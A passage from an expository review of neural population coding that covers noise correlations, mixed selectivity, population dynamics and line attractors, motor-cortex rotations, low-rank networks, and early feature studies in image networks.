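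Now suppose the noise in the two cells has a correlation of 0.9, so that when one fires more than usual on a trial, the other nearly always does too. Subtracting one count from the other removes most of this shared variation. The difference averages +4 for A and −4 for B, a gap of 8. Its variance is 16 + 16 − 2 × 0.9 × 16 = 3.2, so its standard deviation is about 1.8 and d′ is about 4.5. The table adds variations on the example, with the share of correct answers an ideal observer would reach if A and B were equally likely and the noise followed a bell curve.

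| What the observer uses | Noise correlation | d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | none | 1.0 | 69% |
| Two cells with opposite preferences | 0 | 1.4 | 76% |
| Two cells with opposite preferences | 0.9 | 4.5 | 99% |
| Two cells with the same preference | 0.9 | 1.0 | 70% |
| One tuned cell and one untuned cell | 0.9 | 2.3 | 87% |

The last row is a problem for a researcher who works cell by cell. A search for selective neurons would discard the untuned cell because its average count is the same for A and B. But its count shows roughly how much of the tuned cell's count is shared noise, and subtracting nine-tenths of the untuned cell's count from the tuned cell's more than doubles d′. Ebitz and Hayden make the same point about real recordings, where untuned neurons can contribute to the direction in state space along which a population separates two conditions.

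A correlation of 0.9 is far above the usual values in the cortex. At a more typical 0.1, the opposed pair reaches a d′ of 1.49, barely better than the 1.41 of independent cells. Shared noise matters more in large groups. If 50 cells prefer A, 50 prefer B, and all share the same fluctuation, subtracting one group's total response from the other's removes it. The limit on the MT pools therefore arises only if cells with the same preference share noise that cells with the opposite preference do not. According to *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021), a review of this theory, noise correlations can be harmless or clearly helpful depending on their fine structure, and analyses of recordings from the retina and the cortex have found helpful patterns.

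### When shared noise sets a ceiling

Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, start from the less favourable pattern that experimenters usually see, in which correlations are positive and grow with the similarity of the cells' tuning. Many researchers had concluded that the brain would gain information by reducing correlations. Moreno-Bote et al. found by analysis and simulation that this does not follow. Only one kind of correlation, which they call differential correlation, limits information. It comes from noise that changes the population's activity exactly as a small change in the stimulus would.

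Suppose the neurons represent the direction of a moving pattern, and something earlier in the visual system jitters, so that on each trial the whole population responds as if the direction were a degree or two away from the true one. A downstream reader cannot separate this from a real change in direction, however many cells it reads. In the notation of *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, f′ is the list of the slopes of all the tuning curves, Σ₀ is the covariance matrix of the ordinary noise (the table of how each pair of cells varies together), and the full noise is

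Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ,

where ε is the size of the differential part. If I₀ is the information that the population would carry without that part, the information it does carry is

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀).

Information here means linear Fisher information, which is the squared d′ of the best weighted sum of the cells' responses for a small stimulus change, divided by the square of that change. As the population grows, I₀ can grow without limit, but I never exceeds 1/ε.

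Inverting the formula gives 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, where 1/I is the variance of the best estimate. If one cell alone estimates direction with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the shared jitter has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the variance with N cells is 100/N + 4. A hundred cells reduce the standard deviation to 2.2 degrees, compared with 1 degree if the cells were independent. A thousand cells reduce it to 2.02 degrees. The MT calculation for identical cells is a special case of this formula, with ε equal to the correlation divided by the information in one cell.

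*Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* describes a pair of cells in V4, a visual area that also carries signals about depth. Both cells were recorded while a monkey judged depth from the slight disparity between the images in its two eyes. Near a disparity of 0.1 degrees, both fired less as the disparity increased. Adding their signals should improve sensitivity, but if both happen to fire less on the same trial, their combined response resembles the response to a slightly larger disparity.

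Such correlations are hard to measure directly. Moreno-Bote et al. expected them to be very small and masked by harmless correlations, although fairly simple decoders can detect their effect. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* looks for that effect in the visual cortex of mice by measuring how well a weighted sum of the recorded cells' activity separates pairs of drift directions. With hundreds of cells recorded together, information grew more slowly than the number of cells. By extrapolation, the study estimated that some tens of thousands of neurons, far fewer than the area contains, would carry 95 per cent of the information about direction. The theory is still being revised. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* notes that the 2014 proof covered only specific forms of noise. It shows that a ceiling on information and differential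 correlations need not occur together in general, although they do when the experimenter records increasingly large samples from one fixed population.

A ceiling on precision weakens one argument for large populations, that more cells always mean more precision. It also gives little support to the single-neuron view, because the limit comes from a pattern of noise shared among neurons, which cannot be detected by recording a single cell.

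### Mixed selectivity

Describing neurons one at a time has been hardest in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Many neurons there respond to mixtures of the current rule, the item in memory and the coming action, and the mixtures differ from cell to cell. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, asked whether these mixtures are useful. They reanalysed recordings from monkeys that saw two pictures in a row, each followed by a one-second delay. In recognition trials, the monkey then saw another pair and judged whether it matched. In recall trials, it had to pick the two original pictures, in order, from a display of three. The two tasks and twelve sequences made 24 conditions.

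Each aspect of the task, such as which picture came first, could still be decoded from the population after the analysts had eliminated each cell's selectivity for that aspect. For example, one cell might fire 10 spikes for picture A in recognition and for picture B in recall, and 2 spikes in the other two cases. Averaged over pictures, it fires 6 spikes in either task, so it has no selectivity for the task. Another cell might fire 10 spikes for A and 2 for B in both tasks. The task can't be decoded from either cell alone, but it can be decoded from the two together, because their counts are equal in recognition and different in recall.

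A reader that merely took a weighted sum of these two cells would fail, however, and the computational argument for mixed selectivity starts from that limitation. To a first approximation, a downstream neuron does take a weighted sum of its inputs and compare it with a threshold. Let x be a cell that is active (1) in recognition and silent (0) in recall, and y a cell that is active for picture A and silent for B. Suppose a downstream neuron must fire for A in recognition and for B in recall, and stay silent otherwise. No choice of weights on x and y will do it. Plotted on two axes, the four conditions are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Adding a cell z that is active only for A in recognition solves the problem, because

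1 − x − y + 2z

equals 1 in the two wanted cases and 0 in the others. With x and y alone, a weighted sum can produce 14 of the 16 ways of dividing four conditions into two groups. With z it can produce all 16.

The third cell helps because its response is a non-linear mixture, not the sum of an effect of the task and an effect of the picture. Cells like it raise the dimensionality of the population's activity, which is the number of independent ways the activity varies across conditions. To measure dimensionality, Rigotti and colleagues considered the roughly 16.8 million ways of dividing 24 conditions into two groups. They estimated how many of these a linear classifier could learn from the recorded cells to a set standard of accuracy. The logarithm of that number indicates the dimensionality. Dimensionality was lower on trials when the monkey made a mistake, and the difference disappeared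 when they removed the non-linear part of the cells' mixed selectivity.

Ebitz and Hayden admire the method but doubt part of the conclusion. A classifier can fail because a dimension is missing or because the responses are noisier. Some errors occur when animals explore alternatives, which makes neural activity noisier, so noise may account for some of the apparent collapse in dimensionality. They also cite studies in which dimensionality rose when animals met new stimuli or changed rewards. The decoding finding is more secure because it does not depend on the error trials, though it shows only that an experimenter can find the information.

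Dimensionality is a property of the whole set of cells, not of any single firing rate. But the non-linear responses of individual neurons produce it, so the experiment also draws attention to what single cells compute. Researchers separately dispute how disorderly the mixtures are and whether the cells fall into distinct types.

### Recording thousands of neurons

Researchers can compute a population vector from cells recorded one after another, but they can measure noise correlations only between cells recorded at the same time. Simultaneous recording also reveals structure that averages hide.

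In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues published calcium-imaging recordings of about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at 2,800 natural images. They ranked the directions in state space by how much the responses varied along them. The variance fell off steadily, with the nth direction carrying about 1/n as much as the first. If the code used only a handful of dimensions, the variance would have dropped to almost nothing after the first few. If the 1/n rule held exactly over 2,800 directions, the first ten would carry about a third of the variance and the first hundred about 60 per cent. Stringer and colleagues argued that this is close to the slowest fall that still keeps the code smooth; with a slower one, tiny changes in an image could produce large changes in the response. The cells in a population can therefore be strongly related without the population's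 activity reducing to two or three dimensions, at least when the stimuli are as varied as natural images.

The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience laboratories, published a brain-wide map in 2025 that pooled recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. All the mice were trained on the same task, turning a small wheel to bring a striped patch on the left or right of a screen to the centre. High-density probes, inserted 699 times, recorded 621,733 units across 279 brain areas, though only about 75,000 of these passed the strictest tests for being single, well-isolated neurons. Signals related to movement and reward appeared almost everywhere, while signals about the visual stimulus were limited to fewer areas.

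The map combines separate recordings, because nobody recorded all the areas at once in one animal. Each probe yielded about 890 units on average. The consortium tested single cells for tuning and also decoded variables from groups of cells. Neither the number of neurons nor the spread of the signals decides between the doctrines, since a signal that appears everywhere might be used in very few places.

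### Statements of the doctrine

In his 2015 essay, Yuste bases his version of the population view on anatomy. A typical pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, probably receives inputs from tens of thousands of cells and sends outputs to as many, mostly through weak connections. In such a network, each cell matters less the more connections it has. He compares recording single neurons to watching a film by studying one pixel at a time. Many brain areas are also active without a stimulus, which is hard to describe with tuning curves. Like the researchers who found concept cells, he thinks it would be too unlikely to find the only cell that responds to a particular face, so he infers that many cells respond to it.

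The comparison with voting supports less than it seems to, because votes still decide an election even when no single vote changes the result. Yuste himself was cautious about the evidence. When the neuroscientist Mikail Rubinov objected that no one had shown that classic network models describe real brains, Yuste replied that he was not yet convinced that experiments had validated any biologically inspired network model, and that a demonstration by intervention was still far off.

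In *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019), Saxena and Cunningham review results on correlated variability, decoding, the dynamics of neural activity and artificial neural networks, and conclude that the field is moving towards the population doctrine. Ebitz and Hayden (2021) concentrate on method. Treating the recorded cells as a view of one larger pattern lets the experimenter study single trials, on which one cell's spikes are usually too noisy to predict the animal's performance. In 2010, Marlene Cohen and John Maunsell recorded groups of V4 cells and found the direction in state space that best separated trials on which the monkey attended to one place from trials on which it attended to another. A trial's position along this direction predicted how quickly and accurately the monkey detected a faint change.

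### Sherrington against Hopfield

The philosopher and neuroscientist David Barack and the neurologist John Krakauer gave the population view its most explicit philosophical defence in 2021. They call the older view "Sherringtonian", after Charles Sherrington, the physiologist who studied reflexes. They call the newer one "Hopfieldian", after John Hopfield, the physicist who showed in 1982 how a network of simple units could store memories as stable patterns of activity. They deny that the dispute is about how many neurons to count, since nobody thought that one retinal cell could capture a whole scene.

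The two views differ in what they put at the first level of an explanation. If a ball breaks a window, the ball's impact is the first-level explanation. The way somebody threw the ball explains its speed, and only indirectly the broken window. A Sherringtonian puts particular neurons and their connections at the first level. In the dot experiments, for example, MT cells signal motion, cells in a parietal area called LIP add up those signals over time, and the animal chooses when the total reaches a threshold. A Hopfieldian puts a space of possible states at the first level and treats computation as movement through that space or transformation of one space into another. Neurons and synapses come in at the second level, to explain why the space has the shape it has. Barack and Krakauer point out that many LIP cells do not individually show the steady build-up of evidence, although it is evident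 when their activity is combined.

Barack and Krakauer's argument for the Hopfieldian side begins with a demanding notion of representation. A thought is about something, can be mistaken, can occur when its object is absent, and combines with other thoughts. They then ask how neurons and connections could carry such contents, and find problems with each option.

If every neuron has only one content, the brain needs an excessive number of circuits. A wave for help and a wave hello may be the same movement, but they have different causes, so each would need its own pathway. If one neuron has several contents, with one range of firing rates meaning "bear" and another "briar", the cells that receive its output may be unable to use them. It is also hard to assign a whole thought, such as that snow is white, to single neurons. Having one cell represent it is an extreme version of the grandmother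 cell. If separate cells represent snow, white and the link between them, nothing represents the whole thought.

Barack and Krakauer make a similar argument about computation. They accept that a single neuron can compute "one or the other but not both", contrary to an old claim. Their example is a cell that gives one input a weight of −1 and the other +1, and responds to the size of the total whatever its sign. They note that experimenters have seen such computations in human cortical cells in a dish. But they object that every new combination would need another dedicated circuit. A Sherringtonian has only nodes and connections to explain computation, and they say that nobody has described how the connections could reconfigure fast enough to do it.

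Finally, they claim that the Hopfieldian view covers more cases, because any circuit of neurons is also a system moving through a state space, but some such systems may have no useful description neuron by neuron. They treat the apparent counterexamples as secondary. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, look like single neurons with a definite content. But artificial networks trained to keep track of position develop such cells too, so the population's solution to the problem might explain the cells. They also place the brain's specific wiring at the second level, and accept Sherringtonian circuits in the sense organs and the spinal cord.

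### The reply from cells and synapses

Populations act only through their members. A trajectory through state space changes direction because particular cells receive particular inputs through their synapses, and the spinal cord receives spikes from individual axons. In Hopfield's network, activity settles into attractors, states to which it returns after a small disturbance. The strengths of the connections, or weights, determine what those states are, so explaining why the network recalls one memory and not another requires looking at the weights. Barack and Krakauer can answer, using their distinction between levels, that the weights explain the attractors and the attractors explain the recall. In that case both explanations are true, and much of the dispute is about which to give first.

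Their argument about contents works best against the view that a single cell must represent a whole thought, such as that snow is white, and few people hold that view. They grant that a Sherringtonian can accept population codes, as long as each neuron contributes through its own properties and connections, so several connected cells could represent the thought together. Their claim that connections cannot change quickly is also open to doubt. Synapses strengthen and weaken within a fraction of a second in response to recent firing, and a 2008 model of short-term memory by Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks relies on these changes.

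The Hopfieldian view's claim to wider coverage can count against it. If every system of neurons moves through a state space, saying that a particular one does rules nothing out. The useful claims are more specific, such as that the space has few dimensions or that its geometry predicts the animal's errors, as Rigotti and colleagues argued. Evidence can support or refute these claims, and someone who believes that neurons and synapses come first in explanation can accept them.

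Barack and Krakauer's strongest claims are about which cells matter. They hold that trajectories look the same whichever neurons an experimenter samples, and that specific connections are irrelevant at the first level of explanation. Sampling is only observation, but silencing cells would test whether the connections are secondary. If they are, silencing fifty cells picked at random should disturb a behaviour about as much as silencing fifty picked for their place in the wiring. But Barack and Krakauer also allow for "keystone" cells that drive a population's activity in certain contexts, so their view could accommodate a large effect from the chosen fifty, while a Sherringtonian would take the same effect as confirmation of the single-neuron view.

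## Computation as change in population activity over time

Barack and Krakauer describe computation as movement through a state space. That explains little until somebody says what makes the state move one way and not another, and the dynamical view of neural populations is an attempt to do so. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, start from the equation

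dx/dt = f(x, u),

where x is the list of the neurons' firing rates, dx/dt is how fast each rate is changing, and u is the input from elsewhere in the brain. If the input simply adds to what the population would do by itself, this becomes dx/dt = f(x) + u. The function f reflects the connections between the neurons and the properties of the cells.

Vyas and colleagues compare a population of neurons to a pendulum. A pendulum's position and velocity together determine where it will go next, unless someone pushes it, which counts as an input. Position alone is not enough, because the pendulum passes through its lowest point moving both left and right. Similarly, the firing rates of the whole population may predict what a neuron will do next much better than that neuron's own rate does. On this view, a cell's tuning can be incidental. A motor cortex cell may fire more before leftward reaches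 only because the population's path for those reaches runs through states in which that cell is active.

### Fixed points and a memory made of two neurons

A fixed point is a state at which dx/dt is zero, so the activity stays there until an input moves it. The simplest useful example has two neurons, each connected to itself and to the other with strength 0.5:

dx/dt = −x + Wx, where every entry of W is 0.5.

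The −x term makes each neuron's activity leak away, and time is in units of that leak. Activity is relative to a baseline, so it can be negative. For the separate neurons, the equation gives

dx₁/dt = 0.5(x₂ − x₁) and dx₂/dt = 0.5(x₁ − x₂).

Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the activities never changes, and subtracting them shows that the difference shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. If the network starts at (3, 1), the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. After one unit of time the state is about (2.37, 1.63), after three it is about (2.05, 1.95), and it settles at (2, 2). Starting at (4, 0) also leads to (2, 2), while starting at (5, 1) leads to (3, 3). Once settled, the network retains only the sum of its starting activities. Its fixed points, the states with x₁ = x₂, form a line, and neuroscientists call this line a line attractor because activity returns to it after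 a disturbance.

The network can also add up evidence. An input of 0.5 to each neuron for two units of time moves the state from (2, 2) to (3, 3), where it remains after the input stops. An input that excites one neuron and inhibits the other by the same amount has no lasting effect.

Once the state had settled, an electrode in either neuron could read the stored number, so the example does not show that single-cell recording misses the memory. But a recording from one cell would not explain why the activity lasts. If the connections between the two neurons were cut, the activity of each would decay to zero. The memory also depends on precise connection strengths. If all four connections had strength 0.49, the sum would fall to 37 per cent of its value after 50 units of time, and at 0.51 it would grow without limit. Vyas and colleagues note that linear systems can store a value this way only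 if they are finely tuned.

Real neurons don't respond linearly, because their firing rates level off. Consider a single neuron that excites itself through such a curve:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x).

The function tanh rises through zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. This neuron has fixed points at 0 and at about 1.9 and −1.9. Linearisation replaces the curve with its tangent at a fixed point, which is a good approximation only close to that point. The tangent's slope is −1 + 2(1 − tanh²x), which is +1 at zero, so small deviations from zero grow. At 1.9 and −1.9 the slope is about −0.83, so small deviations shrink. The neuron therefore rests in one of two states, and a push switches it only if it carries the activity past zero. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026) uses a one-bit memory of this kind to illustrate the whole framework. With many neurons, the slope becomes a matrix, which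 gives the directions in state space along which small deviations grow, shrink, persist or rotate.

Vyas and colleagues describe a case in mice much like the one-bit memory. While a mouse waited to make a movement, activity in a frontal motor area moved towards one of two stable states, one for each direction of movement. When Inagaki and colleagues (2019) disturbed the activity with light, it usually returned to the state it had left, but occasionally it went to the other state and the mouse made the wrong movement.

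### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

Because nobody can write down f for a piece of cortex, researchers often instead study a recurrent neural network, in which the units' activity at each step feeds back into the same units at the next. They train it either to reproduce recordings or to perform the animal's task. Training adjusts the connections but doesn't show how the network works, and in 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed a way to find out.

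Their method defines a quantity q, the squared length of dx/dt, which measures how fast the state is changing and is zero at a fixed point. The researcher keeps the trained connections fixed and adjusts the state to minimize q. In the two-neuron memory, q is ½(x₁ − x₂)², so a search from (3, 1), where q is 2, moves to (2, 2). The search also finds unstable fixed points, which a simulation would almost never reach because activity moves away from them. For example, in the self-exciting neuron, a search that starts near zero ends at zero.

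The starting points of the search matter because a large network has many fixed points that it never comes near. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) starts from states that the network passed through while performing its task, and *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 such states. Some searches stop at slow points, where q is small but not zero. Researchers keep many of these because a trained network rarely has a perfect line attractor and often has a row of states where activity hardly drifts. The 2020 study looked for points where the drift was much smaller than the changes that the linear approximation had to describe. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) counted only true fixed points, with q below 10⁻¹⁰. After the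 search, the researcher linearises around each point and works out how the inputs move the state from one region to another.

### Rotations in motor cortex

Researchers had argued for decades about whether motor cortex cells represent the hand's velocity, muscle force or something else. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, asked instead whether the cells' activity changes over time according to a simple rule. Monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for it. In some sessions, barriers made them reach along a curved path. The experimenters recorded 469 neurons one at a time in four monkeys, and another 364 units with implanted arrays in two of them. Each of the nine datasets included 27 to 108 kinds of reach.

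The fit takes several steps. At each moment the researchers subtracted a neuron's average over all reaches, which left only the differences between reaches. They then used principal components analysis to reduce the population to the six directions with the most variation. From each state and the next, 10 milliseconds later, they calculated the rate of change, and they looked for the matrix M that best predicted it from the state:

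dx/dt = Mx.

They did this for 200 milliseconds of activity, beginning as preparation gave way to movement. They also required M to be skew-symmetric, meaning that the influence of one direction on another is the exact opposite of the influence in return. In two dimensions such a matrix gives

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁,

so the state always moves at right angles to the line between it and the origin, and travels in a circle at ω radians per second. The method, called jPCA, then picks the plane with the fastest rotation.

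The plane that best showed rotation in the population's activity held, on average, 28 per cent of the variation in the data. The state rotated in the same direction for every reach, even for reaches in opposite directions, and completed one to one and a half cycles, although a reach is not rhythmic. The starting point of the rotation depended on the state during the wait before the reach. A skew-symmetric matrix, which can describe only rotations, predicted the changes in the state nearly as well as an unrestricted matrix. It did poorly on simulated populations tuned to the hand's velocity, or to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. The rotation was, if anything, slightly slower for fast reaches. In one monkey it was 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones, and in another it was 12.2 and 13.5. Fast reaches produced larger circles, whereas under most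 theories of motor cortex their activity should have unfolded faster.

Churchland and colleagues also showed that adding two rotations, one fast and one slow, could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The fit used different amplitudes and phases for each kind of reach, so it shows only that rotations could generate muscle activity.

The dynamical view also offers an answer to the old question of how the cortex can prepare a movement without making it. If a muscle responds to the summed firing rates of two neurons, raising one by ten spikes per second and lowering the other by ten has no effect on the muscle. Vyas and colleagues report that activity during preparation lies largely in directions that cancel out at the output in this way. Preparation can then set the starting point for the activity that produces the movement.

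### The dispute over rotations

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, challenged this reading. They argue mainly that rotations appear whenever neurons fire in sequence. If one cell's activity rises and falls slightly before another's, a plot of one against the other is a loop. Subtracting the average over reaches does not remove the loop if the sequence is stronger for some reaches than for others. Reaches with a weaker sequence than average start on the opposite side of the loop but turn in the same direction. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (2021) reports strong rotations in a network trained on a decision task, and likewise describes them as a by-product of sequential activity.

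Vyas and colleagues reply that the rotations produced by sequences differ from those in the recordings. Motor cortex cells often have several peaks of activity, and their peaks come at different times for different reaches, which a fixed sequence does not explain. Complicated single-cell responses don't automatically produce rotations either, since the supplementary motor area, which sends signals to motor cortex, and the muscles both have such responses without rotations. Krishna Shenoy co-wrote both this review and the 2012 paper, so this is the defenders' account.

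Firing rates change smoothly, neurons are correlated with one another, and similar reaches produce similar activity. Any data with these three properties might appear to contain dynamics. To test this, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham developed a method in 2017 that compares the real recordings with artificial datasets that have the same correlations but are otherwise random. According to Vyas and colleagues, the recordings contained more dynamical structure than these simpler features would produce. The result answers the charge that the rotations are a statistical artefact. It does less to answer Lebedev and colleagues, because a sequence of activity that differs between reaches would not be an artefact in this sense.

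It also leaves open where the rotations come from. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021), monkeys tried to hold their arm still while a load pushed it about three centimetres. Rotations appeared in motor cortex and also in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and the position of the body. Rotations therefore don't show that an area generates movement by itself, and a loop that runs through the arm and back could produce them. Churchland and colleagues had pointed out that feedback from the arm cannot account for the first 150 milliseconds, before the hand moves, but they did not claim that the loop lies entirely within the cortex. Vyas and colleagues cite later work in which the cortex needed continuous input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to generate a skilled movement. *Neuronal travelling waves explain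 rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) proposes that the rotations come from waves of activity spreading across the tissue. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (2020) suggests that whatever produces the rotations in reaching does not apply to hand and arm movements in general.

A rotation summarizes population activity during reaching well, but the recordings cannot separate the population's own rule, f, from its input, u. A population that follows its own rule and one that receives a rotating input would trace the same path.

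### Testing the limits with brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface provides a more direct test. Electrodes record a set of motor cortex neurons, and a formula converts their activity into the movement of a cursor on a screen. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* (2019), a review of research on voluntary movement, explains that only the recorded neurons control the cursor and that the experimenter knows the formula exactly. If the experimenter changes the formula, the animal has to produce different activity to succeed.

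Patrick Sadtler and colleagues used this in 2014 to test whether a manifold constrains neural activity or only summarizes what the animal happened to do. They first measured the manifold while monkeys moved the cursor normally, then changed the formula in one of two ways. Suppose two cells nearly always rise and fall together, so that their activity stays close to the line x₁ = x₂. If the new formula reverses the cursor's response to their sum, the monkey can succeed by using familiar patterns in a new way. If the cursor now follows their difference, the monkey has to produce patterns away from the line. Monkeys learned the first kind of change within a few hours but had much more trouble with the second.

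Vyas and colleagues describe two follow-ups. In 2018 Matthew Golub and colleagues found that monkeys learned the easier changes mostly by reusing patterns they had already produced and assigning them to new directions, even when other patterns inside the manifold would have moved the cursor faster. In 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues found that monkeys given several days to practice the harder changes improved by producing patterns outside the original manifold. The manifold therefore limits what an animal can do quickly, but practice can alter it. In simulations by Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar (2019), producing new patterns required large changes to the network's connections, while reusing old patterns required only different inputs or smaller changes, which may explain why the two kinds of learning differ.

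These experiments concern which states a population can reach. A limit on those states could arise without any dynamics, for instance if the cells share the same few inputs. The dynamical view also predicts that the order of the states will be hard to change, just as a swinging pendulum cannot pass through its positions and velocities in reverse order. Oby and colleagues tested this in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025). Using an interface, they challenged monkeys to produce the natural time course of their motor cortex activity backwards, and the monkeys could not do it. This is stronger evidence than the rotations, because the animals had a reason to change the order. Longer training might still make the order easier to change, since in the earlier work monkeys that failed to leave the manifold in hours managed it in days. The result also doesn't show whether the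 constraint lies in the motor cortex or in a larger loop that includes it.

### Selecting motion or colour

The same ideas apply to decisions. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) gave two monkeys a harder version of the moving-dot task from the MT experiments. The dots were red or green, and a cue indicated whether to report their main direction or their main colour. The dots stayed on for three-quarters of a second, and the strength of the motion and of the colour varied at random. The experimenters recorded 388 single units and 1,014 multi-unit signals, most of them in separate sessions, from an area of prefrontal cortex involved in eye movements.

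Mante and colleagues tested whether the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. They reduced the population activity to 12 principal components and used regression to find directions within them for choice, motion, colour and context. During a trial, the state moved gradually along the choice direction, with a temporary bulge in the motion and colour directions. In one monkey, strong motion that the monkey should ignore made a larger bulge than moderate motion that it should report. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on its choice, while the moderate motion had a large effect. The irrelevant signal had therefore reached the prefrontal cortex, and something there stopped it from influencing the decision. The other monkey's motion signals showed the same pattern, but its colour signals were ambiguous.

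Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on the task, with a motion input, a colour input and a context input, and read its choice from a weighted sum of its units. They analysed the network's fixed points and found an approximate line attractor for the choice. Motion and colour both push the state off the line. As the state relaxes back, it ends up further along the line if the input was relevant, and close to where it started if it was not.

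Two neurons are enough to reproduce this. Motion pushes the first neuron, colour pushes the second, and the choice is the value on which both settle. In the motion context, apart from these inputs, the first neuron holds its value and the second moves toward it, so dx₁/dt = 0 and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁. In the colour context, the roles are reversed.

| Context | State after a motion push | Settles at | State after a colour push | Settles at |
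|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both inputs arrive at full strength in both contexts, but only the relevant one has a lasting effect. The connections in this example differ between contexts. In the trained network they are fixed, and the context input moves the network's state to another region, where the units' response curves have different slopes. A unit passes on changes in its input much more strongly on the steep part of its curve than on the flat part. For tanh, the slope is 1 at an input of zero and 0.07 at an input of 2. The effective connections can therefore change as fast as the context signal arrives, without any change in the synapses. This weakens Barack and Krakauer's objection that connections between neurons cannot reconfigure quickly enough to explain flexible thought.

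Whether the prefrontal cortex works this way is unsettled. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear dynamical models to responses in monkeys' prefrontal cortex and found that two mechanisms explained them equally well. In one, the context changes the dynamics within the area. In the other, it changes the inputs, but only slightly, as a mild form of attention in sensory areas might and a strict filter would not. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), including Mante and Sussillo, conclude that individuals differ in how they solve such tasks. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) also found that activity builds up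 along a line only early in the decision and then rotates. Line attractors have been easier to support elsewhere, for example in the mouse hypothalamus, where experimenters have tested one by stimulating cells.

### Low-rank networks: from dynamics back to wiring

Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) suggest that dynamics on a manifold may be a general principle of neural computation. If so, something in the wiring has to keep activity on the manifold, though how many dimensions a recording shows also depends on how varied the task is. Srdjan Ostojic's group in Paris has developed a theory of which wiring would do it. In the simplest case, the connection from neuron j to neuron i has the strength

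Wᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ.

Each neuron contributes to one shared total with its weight in n and receives that total back with its weight in m, so the connection matrix has rank one. In a network of a thousand neurons, 2,000 numbers then determine all million possible connections. The two-neuron memory is an example, with m = (1, 1) and n = (0.5, 0.5).

The input neurons receive from one another always points along m, so activity in any other direction decays. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves this for networks of any low rank. In a linear network of rank one, activity along m persists if the sum of all the products mᵢnᵢ is 1, decays if the sum is smaller, and grows if it is larger. A rotation takes place in a plane, so it needs a matrix of at least rank two.

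Cell classes also have a role in this theory. Dubreuil and colleagues (2022), in *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, analysed how networks trained on standard neuroscience tasks solved them. For several tasks, raising the number of dimensions was enough, and the neurons' connection weights could be randomly distributed without forming groups. Tasks that require the same input to lead to different outputs, as in the motion and colour experiment, needed distinct groups of neurons. The network switched between input-output mappings by changing how strongly one group responded.

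Suppose all four connections in the two-neuron example have strength 1. If the context signal holds the second neuron on the flat part of its curve, changes in that neuron no longer affect the rest of the network, which leaves the motion-context network in the table. Holding the first neuron there instead gives the colour-context network. Each neuron stands for a class of cells. Here the irrelevant input would also disappear from the flattened neuron's firing, contrary to what Mante and colleagues saw. A larger network could avoid that by also sending each input to cells whose response the context does not change. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, use networks of this kind to study the competing accounts of selection.

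Barack and Krakauer held that particular cells and connections don't matter at the first level of explanation. Low-rank theory supports this view in part, since any two cells with the same weights are interchangeable, but the wiring still matters. Suppose a linear memory has a thousand cells, and the products of each cell's weights add up to 1. Silencing a random hundred cells lowers the sum to about 0.9, and the memory then fades over about ten times a single cell's own decay time. Silencing the hundred cells with the largest products would make it fade sooner, and how much sooner depends on how unevenly the products are spread.

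## Feature dictionaries: replacing neurons with sparse directions

Research on the inner workings of artificial networks also began with single neurons. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk about image networks, Olah proposed first understanding all the neurons, then the weights that connect them. After thousands of hours of studying neurons, mostly in the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) held in *Zoom In* that features are the fundamental units of a network and correspond to directions in activation space, but that a single neuron is often a good enough direction.

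Their best example was a family of curve detectors. Each neuron responds to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together the family covers every orientation. Some of the evidence resembled Hubel and Wiesel's. Olah and his colleagues collected the photographs that excited a neuron most, tested it with artificial curves, and rotated images until one neuron stopped responding and the next in the family started. They also generated images to excite a neuron as strongly as possible, and these images showed curves. Finally, they built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

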